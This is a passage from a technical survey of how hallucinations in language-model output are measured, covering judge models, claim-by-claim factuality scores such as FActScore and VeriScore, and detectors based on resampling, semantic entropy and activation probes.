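*HalluScan* (2026) uses the second approach and scores a response by the share of its claims that the judge labels as supported. The hallucination score is one minus that share. With a perfect judge, the original Harwick summary would get a hallucination score of 0.8.

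The wording of the prompt can change that result. The *HalluScan* prompt has the judge use general knowledge as well as the supplied text. A judge with the bridge's construction date in its training data could then accept the 1931 claim, and the score would drop to 0.6. To measure faithfulness, the prompt has to rule out outside knowledge explicitly. Even then, outside knowledge may influence the judge, as Qi and colleagues found with true additions.

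Judges can also be biased towards longer answers, or whichever answer comes first. *HalluScan* spells out the criteria for each rating and shuffles the claims to reduce both effects. Judges may also give higher scores to output from their own model family. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* describes a benchmark, FACTS Grounding, that combines the scores of several judge models.

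The main drawback of judge models is cost. LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* notes that checking a response sentence by sentence with GPT-4 could easily cost more than ten times as much as generating it. Newer models are cheaper, but judges still cost much more than small checkers. Si and colleagues compared the two on 1,200 claims from twelve datasets.

| Checker | Macro-F1 | Cost of 1,200 checks |
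|---|---|---|
| FaithLens (8 billion parameters) | 86.4 | $0.10 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.1 | $15.30 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning | 84.4 | $1.20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.0 | $11.40 |
| o3 | 82.1 | $8.80 |
| GPT-4o | 76.1 | $7.30 |

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims. On the same data, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B scored 80.7 and AlignScore 75.6. FaithLens's 0.3-point lead over GPT-5.2 is too small to mean much, but it cost about 1/150 as much to run.

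These scores are not comparable with the leaderboard's, since the metric and the data both differ. Si and colleagues used a cleaned version of the data because earlier researchers found that 9.1% of the original examples were ambiguous and 6.6% were mislabelled. Those examples limit how high any checker can score on the original benchmark.

### The latest results

By November 2026, the top five places on the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard belonged to "decision models", which answer closed questions with probabilities instead of text. Their output resembles that of trained checkers, but they can answer many kinds of question, as judge models can. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) lists nimble-v4-max first at 79.5%, Clef second at 79.0%, and the next three between 78.5% and 78.7%. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B had scored 77.4% two years earlier, so the best published score had risen by only about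 two points.

Hobbs and Hinson's commercial system, GauntletScore, combines three models. Two decision models check every claim. Unless both find, with high confidence, that the document supports the claim, a general-purpose model checks it too. The system counts evidence against a claim only if two of the three models agree. It scored 79.51%, with a 95% confidence interval of 78.47% to 80.53%. That interval includes the scores of the top four decision models, so the test does not establish that any of them is better or worse than GauntletScore.

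Combining models did not clearly help either. On a sample of 2,992 claims, the full system scored 80.00% and the general-purpose model alone scored 79.63%, a difference well within the margin of error. The decision models were more useful for screening. They settled 20% of the claims without the third model and were correct on 98.7% of them.

Checkers with similar average scores can make different kinds of mistakes. Used alone, each of the two decision models accepted about 89% of supported claims and caught about 67% of unsupported ones. If only 100 of 1,000 claims were unsupported, such a checker would raise about 99 false alarms and 67 correct warnings. The general-purpose model was stricter, which suits someone who wants to find as many errors as possible and has time to review the warnings.

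### Where checkers go wrong

#### Evidence in more than one sentence

A checker that compares each summary sentence with one source sentence at a time may miss support that is spread across two. For example, a summary might say "Repairs to the Mill Road bridge begin in March" when the article names the bridge in its first sentence and gives the month in its second. Laban and colleagues tried giving SummaC two source sentences at a time, but this raised balanced accuracy only from 74.4% to 74.7%.

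Some cases require more than joining two sentences. In an example from Tang and colleagues, a guest on a television programme says that airlines regard weather and labour problems as outside their control. A second guest accepts the excuse for weather but not for labour. According to the summary, experts disagree with the airlines about both. To find the error, a checker has to connect the two guests' remarks and determine that the second guest agreed about the weather.

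Shared wording can also mislead a checker. When Rao and colleagues trained a version of their model by rewarding correct labels and the right format, it often accepted claims that reused the document's phrases. Such a checker would miss errors such as the claim that the council voted "at Mill Road".

#### Long documents

Many entailment classifiers can read only a few hundred words at once. Faujdar and Kadvani first gave theirs the opening 800 characters of each source, although half the sources were longer than 3,458 characters. Its AUROC was 0.567. Doubling the limit raised this to 0.629, but doubling it again lowered it to 0.577 because the text was longer than the classifier could handle well. Scoring the whole source in chunks, as SummaC does, raised the AUROC to 0.683 but required about twenty times as many classifier calls.

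Long articles remain difficult to check, even though current models can read much longer texts. On the part of LLM-AggreFact that pairs full news articles with summaries of several sentences, the six systems with the highest overall averages scored only 63.9% to 67.8%. GauntletScore scored 76.5%, its largest lead on any dataset. It may have done better on these longer summaries because it checks each part of a claim separately, but Hobbs and Hinson did not test that explanation in isolation.

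#### Numbers in another form

A summary that says "nine councillors voted" is faithful to a source that reports a 7 to 2 vote, but checking it requires addition. Rao and colleagues turned school arithmetic problems into short documents, each with one correct and one incorrect claim about the answer. ThinknCheck labelled 52.2% of the claims correctly and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B 51.3%, both barely better than guessing. Adding arithmetic and science examples to ThinknCheck's training raised its accuracy to 61.0%.

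Ranges are another problem. CH-Wang and colleagues give the example of a forecast of 13 to 19 named storms, "including six to nine hurricanes". A model's summary changed this to "six to 11 hurricanes" and got everything else right. A simple rule that flags numbers missing from the source would catch the 11, but it would also flag the nine councillors. Such a rule is useful for choosing which claims to check again, but not for deciding whether they are wrong.

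#### Copying the source

A system can get a nearly perfect faithfulness score by copying the first sentence of every article. A copied sentence such as "Harwick council voted 7 to 2 on Tuesday to close the Mill Road bridge" is faithful, but it leaves out when the repairs begin. Copying works especially well on news articles because their first sentences usually contain the main point.

Some summarisers copy heavily from the source even when nobody is trying to game a measure. Katwe and colleagues found that about 97% of the words in summaries by BART and its smaller version, DistilBART, also appeared in the source. They treat new wording as a sign of possible hallucination, so nearly all of these summaries scored as low-risk. Their measure doesn't show whether a summary with little new wording is good, or whether new wording is a sound paraphrase.

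A ranking based only on faithfulness, such as Vectara's leaderboard, can reward a system that avoids errors by saying very little. FACTS Grounding guards against this by having judges first decide whether a response properly addresses the user's request, and then whether the document supports the response. For summaries, an evaluator can write a few questions about each source document's main points and count how many the summary answers. Reporting that count, the summary's length and the share of copied text alongside the faithfulness score makes such systems much easier to spot.

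## Checking the claims in a long open-ended answer

A long open-ended answer, such as a biography or an explanation, may contain dozens of claims, and the prompt supplies no document to check them against. The checker therefore has to find evidence for each claim before judging it. Most methods since 2023 use the same basic procedure, usually called "decompose-then-verify".

### The procedure

Suppose someone asks a model about the invented Mill Road bridge, and it answers: "The Mill Road bridge in Harwick dates from 1931 and is the prettiest in the county. It closed in 2024 because of cracks."

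1. Split the answer into claims. One of them is "It closed in 2024."
2. Rewrite each claim so that it makes sense alone. This one becomes "The Mill Road bridge in Harwick closed in 2024."
3. Drop anything that nobody can check, such as the opinion about the prettiest bridge.
4. Look for evidence in a fixed source such as Wikipedia, or on the web. The claim itself often serves as the search query.
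5. Judge whether the evidence supports each claim.
6. Combine the verdicts. If the evidence supports the two dates but not the cracks, the answer has two supported claims out of three, or 67%.

Step 5 is much like checking a summary against its source, and entailment checkers or judge models can do it. But the earlier steps determine which claims and evidence the checker receives.

### From biographies to any subject

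In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) started with biographies because they contain mostly specific, objective facts and Wikipedia covers many people reasonably well. They asked three commercial systems to write about 183 people. A language model split each biography into "atomic facts", short sentences that each contain one piece of information, and annotators corrected the splits. Other annotators then compared each fact with Wikipedia and marked it supported, not supported or irrelevant. An answer's FActScore is the share of its facts that Wikipedia supports. A model's score is the average over its answers, excluding abstentions.

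InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%. These systems are out of date, but their scores show how much step 3 matters. Irrelevant facts stayed in the denominator, and PerplexityAI produced many by often copying search results that had little to do with the person. Without the irrelevant facts, its score would have been about 85%.

The human labels cost $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version that retrieves Wikipedia passages and uses a language model to judge whether each fact is true. They report an error rate below 2%, but this is the gap between the automatic and human scores for a whole system, so wrong verdicts in opposite directions cancel out. Getting an error that low also requires choosing the best variant for each system. One variant came within 1.4 points of the human score for InstructGPT and ChatGPT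 but was 9.9 points too low for PerplexityAI. Another was within a point for PerplexityAI but 5 to 7 points too high for the other two. Someone testing a new model wouldn't know which variant would be more accurate, though both ranked the three systems correctly.

In 2024, Wei and colleagues extended the method to other subjects. They released LongFact, a set of prompts that GPT-4 wrote on 38 topics, and SAFE, a checker that uses Google Search. SAFE splits an answer into claims and has a model rewrite each one and decide whether it is relevant to the question. It then runs up to five searches before giving a verdict on a claim. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) calculate in *EAVer* that checking a single claim can take 13 calls to a model or search engine.

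*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) identifies several faults in SAFE. Its developers had tested it only on the FActScore biographies, so there was little evidence of how it handles other subjects. Its relevance check sometimes discarded claims worth checking. It was also slow and expensive. With GPT-4, the instructions for rewriting claims and checking their relevance cost about $1.70 per 100 claims, excluding the text of the claims themselves.

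SAFE and FActScore also try to check every statement, including that a plant pigment "is like a superhero cape". Song and colleagues' alternative, VeriScore, extracts only claims about an event or state that outside evidence could confirm or refute. It keeps details such as time and place, and uses neighbouring sentences to work out what words like "it" refer to. It then runs one Google search per claim and gives a judge up to ten results.

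Three people compared the claims that VeriScore and SAFE extracted from 120 texts and preferred VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgements. In a second test, people checked 320 claims against the search results, which supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 3% and were inconclusive for 42%. VeriScore labels both of the last two groups "unsupported". Its unsupported claims are therefore mostly ones for which the search found too little evidence, and many may be true. Anyone who reports them as hallucinations should mention this limitation.

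Song and colleagues spent $1,038 on commercial models to check 400 answers from GPT-4o, or about $2.60 per answer, so they trained smaller open models to do the same work. VeriScore is still in use; *Only Say What You Know* (2026), for example, runs it with GPT-5.

### How the score rewards longer answers

FActScore measures only precision, which here means the share of an answer's claims that the evidence supports. A model can get high precision by saying very little. SAFE therefore added a measure of recall, based on a target number of supported claims, K. If an answer has N claims and the evidence supports S of them:

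precision = S / N

recall at K = the smaller of S / K and 1

F1 at K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An answer with no supported claims scores 0. Here are two answers to the same prompt, scored with K = 32, the value Song and colleagues used for LongFact.

| | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 20 | 40 |
| Supported | 18 | 30 |
| Unsupported | 2 | 10 |
| Precision | 0.90 | 0.75 |
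| Recall at 32 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| F1 at 32 | 0.69 | 0.83 |

The long answer scores higher, although it contains ten unsupported claims and the short one only two. Readers who want a broad overview and plan to check the details might agree with that ranking, but those who will copy the answer into a report probably won't. The ranking is wrong as a measure of hallucination, because 25% of the claims in the long answer are unsupported, compared with 10% in the short one.

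Adding claims can raise the score even when most of them are unsupported. While S is below K, F1 at K simplifies to 2S / (N + K), so an extra claim raises the score, on average, if its chance of being supported is more than half the current score. For the short answer, which scores 0.69, that threshold is about 35%. Adding ten claims to it, six of them unsupported, would raise its score to 0.71.

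The choice of K can also reverse the ranking. The table scores the same two answers using published values of K. The last value comes from *FactAlign* (2024), which prompted for as much detail as possible, and the others come from Song and colleagues.

| K | Prompts | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Conversations that users shared with ChatGPT | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| 21 | Requests for simple explanations | 0.88 | 0.86 |
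| 24 | Continuations of non-fiction books | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| 32 | LongFact | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| 100 | LongFact, objects only | 0.30 | 0.43 |

The two answers tie at K = 22. Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims in the answers they collected, so adding a few wordy models to the comparison could reverse the ranking of two unchanged answers. On LongFact, Wei and colleagues' score for GPT-4 Turbo fell from 95.0 out of 100 to 66.4 when K rose from 64 to 178.

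The definition also varies between papers. *Only Say What You Know* sets K to the median number of supported claims. The recall formula printed in *VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) counts all claims, including unsupported ones. With that formula, the short answer would score 0.74 and the long one 0.86.

An answer can also raise its score with trivial truths, because every claim has the same weight. If the long answer added 20 statements like "Harwick is a place", it would have 50 supported claims out of 60, and its score would rise from 0.83 to 0.91 with the same ten errors. Wan, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *FaStfact*, call this a "verbosity blindspot". They propose a different recall:

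recall = 2 / (1 + e^(γ × |S − K′|))

Here K′ is the number of claims that a human annotator finds in that answer, and γ sets how steep the penalty is. With γ = 0.1, the short answer would score 0.90 and the long one 0.63. This removes the reward for padding, but the score no longer measures whether the answer said enough, so an answer consisting of one true claim would score 1.

Some researchers compare answers with a list of facts that a good answer should include. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026) object in *TriQua* that choosing such a list is as subjective as choosing K, and they report only precision. For FActScore, Min and colleagues recommend reporting precision with the abstention rate and the average number of claims per answer, so that readers can see whether a model was accurate, brief or both.

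### Splitting and lost context

In an example from Song and colleagues, SAFE extracts four claims from a description of Longwood House, where Napoleon lived in exile: that the house is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. The first is trivial and the others overlap, so one remark affects the score several times.

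The number of claims depends heavily on how finely a method splits an answer. When Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) ran several methods on the same answers in *ElementCheck*, SAFE checked an average of 94 claims per answer and VeriScore checked 34. For this reason, Belikova and Rykov (2026) warn in *Mycelium* against treating scores from different splitting rules as interchangeable.

Reported error rates for splitting an answer into claims vary widely. Wan and colleagues found problems with 39 of the 57 claims (68%) that SAFE extracted from one answer. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers examined 410 claims from 15 answers and found that only one misrepresented the answer, while 13 made no sense on their own. The researchers used different criteria in the two checks. Wan and colleagues counted repetition and vagueness as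 faults, though a repeated claim can still represent the answer correctly. They also examined only one answer, so their 68% is a weak estimate.

The framework from Metropolitansky and Larson, in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, tests a set of claims against three requirements: the claims must follow from the answer, cover everything in it that can be checked, and each make sense alone.

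These requirements conflict with the goal of keeping claims small. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger give the example "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." A method that extracts the smallest possible facts may produce "France has a population of 64.5 million". A checker could then find a figure that includes the overseas departments and reject the claim. VeriScore keeps the whole sentence as one claim, but a wrong year then makes the entire claim unsupported.

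When a sentence gives a population along with a date and an exclusion, TriQua stores the population as the main fact and attaches the other two as separate qualifiers. If only the year is wrong, the sentence gets two thirds of the credit. On 157 biographies with human labels, TriQua's scores differed from the human ones by an average of 0.082, a modest improvement on VeriScore's 0.090. Partial credit can also be too generous, since most readers would call an answer wrong if it put the right president in the wrong year.

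Other recent methods avoid splitting sentences where they can. ElementCheck first maps how the people, places and things in a sentence are connected. It checks simple sentences whole and examines the parts only when the connections form a long chain or separate groups. On 2,468 sentences covered by both methods, its balanced accuracy was 73.8%, close to VeriScore's 74.4%. It was better than VeriScore at separating false sentences from unsettled ones, and it used 26 model calls per answer instead of 45.

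*DeepFact* (2026), which covers long research reports, also checks whole sentences, to avoid the errors that come from splitting them up. If any part of a sentence is unsettled or wrong, the whole sentence gets that label, so the result doesn't show how much of the sentence was right.

### Missing and outdated evidence

A checker can mark a correct claim as unsupported after looking in the wrong place. Min and colleagues describe a biography of Zamfir Arbore that included the correct claim that he worked for the newspaper *Românul*. An annotator marked it as unsupported because Arbore's Wikipedia page didn't mention it, although the newspaper's page did. For other claims, there may be no evidence to find. Song and colleagues searched extensively but found no evidence for or against one answer's claim that Japanese people saw stuffed tigers before the Meiji era, which began in 1868.

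Search engines usually return short extracts, which averaged 24 words in Wan and colleagues' data. FaStfact therefore downloads the full pages, which averaged about 7,000 words, and selects the most relevant passages. But when Wang and colleagues tried something similar with GPT-4o-mini, balanced accuracy fell from 55.3% to 51.1%, perhaps because the longer text included more irrelevant material. A second search aimed at the doubtful part of the sentence raised balanced accuracy to 70.5% with ordinary extracts, and the share of unsupported sentences that the checker caught rose from 16% to 52%.

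A checker can find the right page and still misread it. Zheng and colleagues give the example of the claim that Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922. A search returns pages that mention both the 1921 prize and its presentation in 1922, and a checker can easily confuse the two years.

Whether a claim passes can also depend on the date of the evidence. A claim about the latest Olympics, for example, can pass when checked against an old copy of Wikipedia and fail when checked against a current web search. Keeping the retrieved passages and the search date lets others recognise these cases later.

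For many subjects, the choice between Wikipedia and the web may matter less. *FactAlign* replaced Google with Wikipedia in SAFE. The correlation with the original results was 0.93 for the number of supported claims but 0.82 for the number of unsupported claims, which matters more when the purpose is to count hallucinations.

### Cost and accuracy of newer checkers

Rajendhran and colleagues found that, for a typical answer of 14 sentences, VeriScore makes 14 model calls to extract 23 claims, runs 23 searches and makes 23 more calls to judge the claims. This takes about 100 seconds. Their own method, VeriFastScore, searches once per sentence, then uses one small trained model to extract and judge all the claims together. It is 6.6 times as fast. Its scores correlated with VeriScore's at 0.80 for individual answers and 0.94 for whole models. But VeriFastScore was trained on VeriScore's verdicts,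 so these correlations show how well it imitates VeriScore, including its mistakes.

EAVer reduces the number of searches by grouping claims about the same subject. If the model is confident about every claim in a group, it judges them without searching. Otherwise, it searches, writes a short note on what it found, and uses that note to judge the whole group. Zheng and colleagues compared EAVer with older methods on human-labelled answers from Wan and colleagues. The search counts are averages over this test and one other.

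| Checker | Searches per answer | Macro-F1 | Unsupported claims accepted as supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 106.9 | 62.1 | 65.6% |
| FActScore | 35.9 | 64.6 | 47.4% |
| VeriScore | 19.2 | 60.9 | 50.3% |
| VeriFastScore | 15.6 | 65.0 | 36.3% |
| GPT-4.1 without search | 0 | 70.7 | 61.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 without search | 0 | 72.2 | 42.1% |
| EAVer (8 billion parameters) | 3.1 | 74.1 | 35.9% |

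Even EAVer accepted more than a third of the unsupported claims. If it checked the long answer with ten unsupported claims out of 40, it would probably miss three or four of them. If it classified all the other claims correctly, it would report a precision of about 0.84 instead of the true 0.75.

GPT-4.1 did better without search than the older methods did with it, which is surprising because those methods also used GPT-4.1. The test may partly explain this. It grades only claims worded closely enough to match a claim in the human labels, and FActScore's short claims often failed to match, so the methods were not all graded on the same claims. Without search, GPT-4.1 also accepted more unsupported claims than FActScore or VeriScore did, and it cannot check events after its training.

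Wan and colleagues' own comparison also suggests that the older methods are too lenient. On their revised F1, the average score was 0.79 using human labels, 0.96 using SAFE, 0.90 using VeriScore and 0.78 using FaStfact, which used about a ninth as many tokens as SAFE. But FaStfact made larger errors on some sets of answers, and these cancel out in the average. It scored biographies at 0.68, compared with 0.52 using the human labels, and another set of open-ended answers at 0.77, compared with 0.89. The human labels also appear to be corrections of FaStfact's output, which would bias the comparison in its favour.

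### True claims that mislead together

Even when every step works correctly, checking individual claims can miss a serious omission. Min and colleagues give the example of a short biography of Mary I of England. It says that she was queen, that her father's annulment removed her from the line of succession, and that she had to live with being declared illegitimate. All of this is true, so the biography's precision is high, but it never explains how she returned to the succession and took the throne.

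A claim can also be wrong about how two facts are connected. One claim in Song and colleagues' data is that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation as one of the best martial artists in the world. A checker could confirm both the victory and the reputation without showing that the victory strengthened the reputation.

Sometimes an answer implies a false connection without stating it. Suppose it says, "Dr Lee took over the ward in May. Deaths there doubled that year." Both sentences are true, but deaths rose because the ward had started taking hospice patients. A checker would mark both sentences correct, even though they would lead many readers to blame Dr Lee for the deaths.

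*FactReasoner* (2025) judges claims jointly, using the logical relations among the claims and the evidence. This can help when claims conflict with each other or with the evidence, but the example about Dr Lee contains no such conflict. To look for this kind of error, an evaluator could ask a few people to read the answer and write down what they conclude from it, then check those conclusions as extra claims.

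## Detecting likely errors without a reference text

Searching for evidence on every claim is slow, and sometimes there is no evidence to find. Reference-free detection instead uses the model's own behaviour to estimate whether an answer is wrong. Most methods rely on signs of uncertainty. A model that has learned a fact well should give it a high probability and repeat it when asked again, but one that hasn't will tend to give different answers.

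The choice of method depends on access to the model. Anyone who can send prompts can collect text, including repeated answers to the same prompt. Some companies also return the probability of each token. Internal activations, the numbers a network computes while producing each token, are usually available only to people who run the model themselves.

### Using text alone

The simplest method, called verbalised confidence, is to ask the model how confident it is. An evaluator might request a number between 0 and 1 with each answer and use one minus that number as the hallucination score. This requires few extra resources, but Kim and colleagues found that models from several families gave high confidence scores to wrong answers. Confidence scores were close to zero when a model declined to answer, but a reader can recognise a refusal without a score.

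Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, compared an answer with other answers to the same prompt. Their most accurate version works as follows.

1. Generate the answer to be checked at temperature 0, so that the model keeps to its most likely tokens.
2. Send the same prompt another 20 times at temperature 1, which lets the answers vary.
3. For each sentence in the first answer, ask a judge model whether each of the 20 samples supports it. Score "yes" as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5.
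4. Average the 20 scores.

Suppose a biography of a chemist says that she was born in Leeds, and 19 of the 20 samples support this. The sentence scores 1/20, or 0.05. If the next sentence says that she won a medal in 1962, and only three samples support that, it scores 17/20, or 0.85.

A version that needs less compute replaces the judge with an entailment classifier. The version that needs the least counts words across all the answers and flags sentences that contain a rare word.

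To test these methods, Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, and labelled all 1,908 sentences by hand. They scored each method by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes precision across all levels of recall. A detector that scored sentences at random would get 73 out of 100, because 73% of the sentences had errors.

| Method | Sentences with any error | Entirely false sentences, leaving out passages that were invented throughout |
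|---|---|---|
| Random scoring | 73.0 | 29.7 |
| GPT-3's average token probability | 83.2 | 38.9 |
| SelfCheckGPT, entailment classifier | 92.5 | 45.2 |
| SelfCheckGPT, judge model | 93.4 | 53.2 |
| Judge model with the opening of the real Wikipedia article instead of samples | 93.6 | 65.3 |

The last column is closer to the usual problem of finding a few errors in a mostly sound answer. SelfCheckGPT does much worse there, and the real article helps much more than resampled answers, so resampling is a poor substitute for evidence when evidence is available.

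SelfCheckGPT can also flag true statements. If a model mentions an obscure but correct detail in one answer and leaves it out of the other 20, the judge finds no support for it and the sentence scores close to 1. The entailment version reduces this problem by ignoring the neutral relation and weighing only entailment against contradiction.

The other drawback is the amount of computation required. The passages averaged eight sentences, so the judge version needs 160 judge calls per passage, on top of generating the 20 extra passages. Fewer samples may be enough, since using four instead of 20 lowered the correlation between SelfCheckGPT's scores and human scores for whole passages only from 0.78 to 0.76.

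### Token probabilities and semantic entropy

Token probabilities from a single answer can indicate likely errors. Manakul and colleagues give the example of a model completing "Lionel Messi is a", where "footballer" is likely to get a high probability. After "John Smith is a", many occupations are about equally likely, so the one the model picks may well be wrong.

Perplexity, a common summary of these probabilities, is one divided by their geometric mean. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, its perplexity is 1 / (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1)^(1/3), or about 2.4. If every token had a probability of 1, the perplexity would be 1.

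Perplexity mixes up doubt about facts with doubt about wording. A model might be sure that Canberra is the capital of Australia but split its probability between "Canberra" and "It's Canberra". *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) deals with this by measuring uncertainty over meanings, using a quantity called semantic entropy:

1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each entails the other.
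3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, and scale the totals so that they sum to 1.
4. Calculate the entropy of the groups, H = −Σ p ln p, where p is a group's total probability.

Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times. Counting each answer equally keeps the example simple and lets the method work when the model returns only text.

| Meaning | Answers | p | −p ln p |
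|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra ("Canberra" three times, "It's Canberra" twice, "The capital is Canberra" once) | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| Sydney ("Sydney" three times) | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| Melbourne ("Melbourne" once) | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| **Semantic entropy** | | | **0.90** |

The entropy is in nats because it is calculated with natural logarithms. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give the maximum of ln 10, or 2.30 nats. Counting each wording as a separate answer would raise the entropy here from 0.90 to 1.50 and overstate the model's uncertainty about the capital.

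Semantic entropy applies to the question, not to any one answer. "Canberra" and "Sydney" both get 0.90 in this example, although only one is right. The entropy would be the same if six answers were "Sydney" and three were "Canberra".

If all ten answers are "Canberra", they form one group with p = 1 and the entropy is 0. The entropy is also 0 if all ten are "Sydney", so it can't reveal a wrong answer that the model gives every time. SelfCheckGPT would miss this error too, because every sample would support the wrong answer.

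*Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) divides a model's total uncertainty into an aleatoric part, which is the spread of answers from one particular model, and an epistemic part, which is uncertainty about whether that model's parameters are the right ones. Semantic entropy is the aleatoric part, so taking more samples to estimate it would not help measure the epistemic part. That depends on how other plausible settings of the parameters would answer, which is very hard to estimate for a model with billions of them.

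### Errors that a model repeats

Kim and colleagues investigated this blind spot by running 14 detection and mitigation methods, including SelfCheckGPT, on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, the two small models from their labelling tests. Seven of the methods were uncertainty-based detectors.

The researchers compared confabulations (errors that no rephrasing corrects), semantic illusions (errors that some rephrasing corrects) and expressed uncertainty using two sets of labels, the first without the "I don't know" instruction and the second with it. The detectors received only the original question each time, so the second labelling changed the groups but not the detectors' task.

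| Seven uncertainty-based detectors | Confabulations | Semantic illusions | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average hallucination score, first labelling | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Average hallucination score, second labelling | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Share missed, first labelling | 34% | 36% | 23% |
| Share missed, second labelling | 50% | 36% | 31% |

The detectors gave their highest scores to expressed uncertainty, which Kim and colleagues do not count as hallucination. A detector adds little if it mainly flags answers that already express doubt. However, the expressed uncertainty label can also cover questions that the model first answered confidently but wrongly, and a detector should flag those answers.

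The 0.61 also comes from only 2% of the wrongly answered questions, so the 0.57 from the second labelling is more reliable.

In the first labelling, the detectors missed confabulations about as often as semantic illusions. In the second, they missed half of the few confabulations that remained. The model always answered these remaining questions wrongly and never admitted doubt, even when invited to, so its answers to them most resemble the ten answers of "Sydney".

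That 50% is a rough figure. The remaining confabulations made up only 4% of the wrongly answered questions, and the standard deviation across the seven detectors was 34 percentage points, so some did far better than others. The mix of errors may also be quite different in larger models, which know more facts.

Detectors that used verbal signs of uncertainty were the worst at finding confabulations, and those that used internal activations were the best. The evidence is thin, because only two methods used verbal signs and four used internal activations, with one method counted in both groups.

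### Reading internal activations

For each token, every layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, often thousands of them, called a hidden state. A probe is a small classifier that predicts something from those numbers. A linear probe calculates

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of learned weights, b is a learned constant, and σ is a function that converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. Training a probe to detect hallucinations requires answers with labels for what is right and wrong. Running the trained probe adds almost no computation, because the model has to compute h anyway.

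A probe could in principle flag an error that the model repeats every time, such as "Sydney", as long as the hidden states behind such errors differ from those behind correct answers.

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) used probes to flag invented names, dates and citations while the model was still writing. They chose entities because each has a clear beginning and end. A detector that checks claims may have to wait until the end of the sentence for the claim to be complete.

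1. They collected more than 20,000 prompts on subjects such as biographies, scientific topics and court cases, and asked models for as many specific details as possible.
2. Claude 4 Sonnet, a 2025 model with access to web search, picked out the entities in the answers and labelled each one as supported, not supported or lacking enough information. Entities with either of the last two labels counted as hallucinated.
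3. The researchers trained a probe to score every token, using the hidden state from a layer about 95% of the way through the network.
4. They gave each entity the score of its highest-scoring token.

An entity's highest token score is more useful than its average because an error may affect only part of the entity. In "born in 2002", for example, only the last two digits may be wrong. Training starts by scoring every token separately and gradually shifts to scoring each entity by its highest token score. By the end, the probe is trained to give at least one token in an invented entity a high score and every token in a real entity a low score.

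A stronger version of the probe also trains LoRA adapters, which are small additions to the model's weights. The adapters can change what the model writes, so the researchers recommend penalizing departures from the original output during training. With that penalty, the AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B was still 0.89 and the model's output barely changed.

They compared the probes with older methods on Llama 3.3 70B.

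| Method | Long factual answers | Long medical answers | Trivia answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Probe with LoRA adapters | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

These are AUROCs for individual entities. The probes' training data included none of the medical prompts, so the probes did not simply learn the test's subjects. Semantic entropy comes from work on short answers, and the researchers had to adapt it for long ones, which may partly explain why it did badly on those.

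The best probe caught 72% of the invented entities in long factual answers, at a cut-off that wrongly flagged 10% of the correct ones. In an answer with 50 entities, five of them invented, it would catch three or four and wrongly flag four or five, so more than half of its warnings would be false.

Obeso and colleagues also tried stopping the model as soon as any token scored above a cut-off and replacing the answer with "I don't know". On a set of hard factual questions, Llama 3.3 70B normally attempted about 80% and got fewer than 30% of those right. Stopping it early raised the share of attempted answers that were right. But a meaningful reduction in hallucinations also removed about half of the correct answers, a loss the researchers consider too large for practical use.

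Probes that detect invented entities may also miss errors in how real entities are related. For example, the BBC summaries include the phrase "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan", in which the name, the city and the office are all real and only "former" is wrong. However, the probes also reached AUROCs of 0.86 and 0.88 on the 70B model's solutions to maths problems, which contain no such entities, so they may have learned a more general sign of error.

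*Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) replaces the linear probe with a small neural network, on the grounds that a weighted sum misses more complicated patterns, and reports better detection of individual hallucinated tokens. Semantic entropy probes predict semantic entropy from the hidden states of one answer, so they don't require resampling. They are somewhat less accurate than resampling, and they probably also miss errors that the model repeats across samples, because they are trained to predict semantic entropy.

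### Having a second model read the answer

Most commercial models do not reveal their activations, but an evaluator can feed their text to an open model and use that model's signals instead. Manakul and colleagues tried this by using LLaMA 30B to compute token probabilities for GPT-3's passages. The average token probability scored 75.4, barely above the 73.0 for random scoring. Manakul and colleagues suggest that LLaMA may give a low probability to a suitable word because the two models' writing styles differ.

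Trained probes transfer much better. When Obeso and colleagues used one model's probe on text from another, the AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the result on the model's own text. Probes on larger models did better, and text from smaller models was easier to check. The probes therefore seem to respond mainly to whether the content is plausible, rather than to the writing model's internal uncertainty. Using a second model takes extra compute because it has to process the whole answer.

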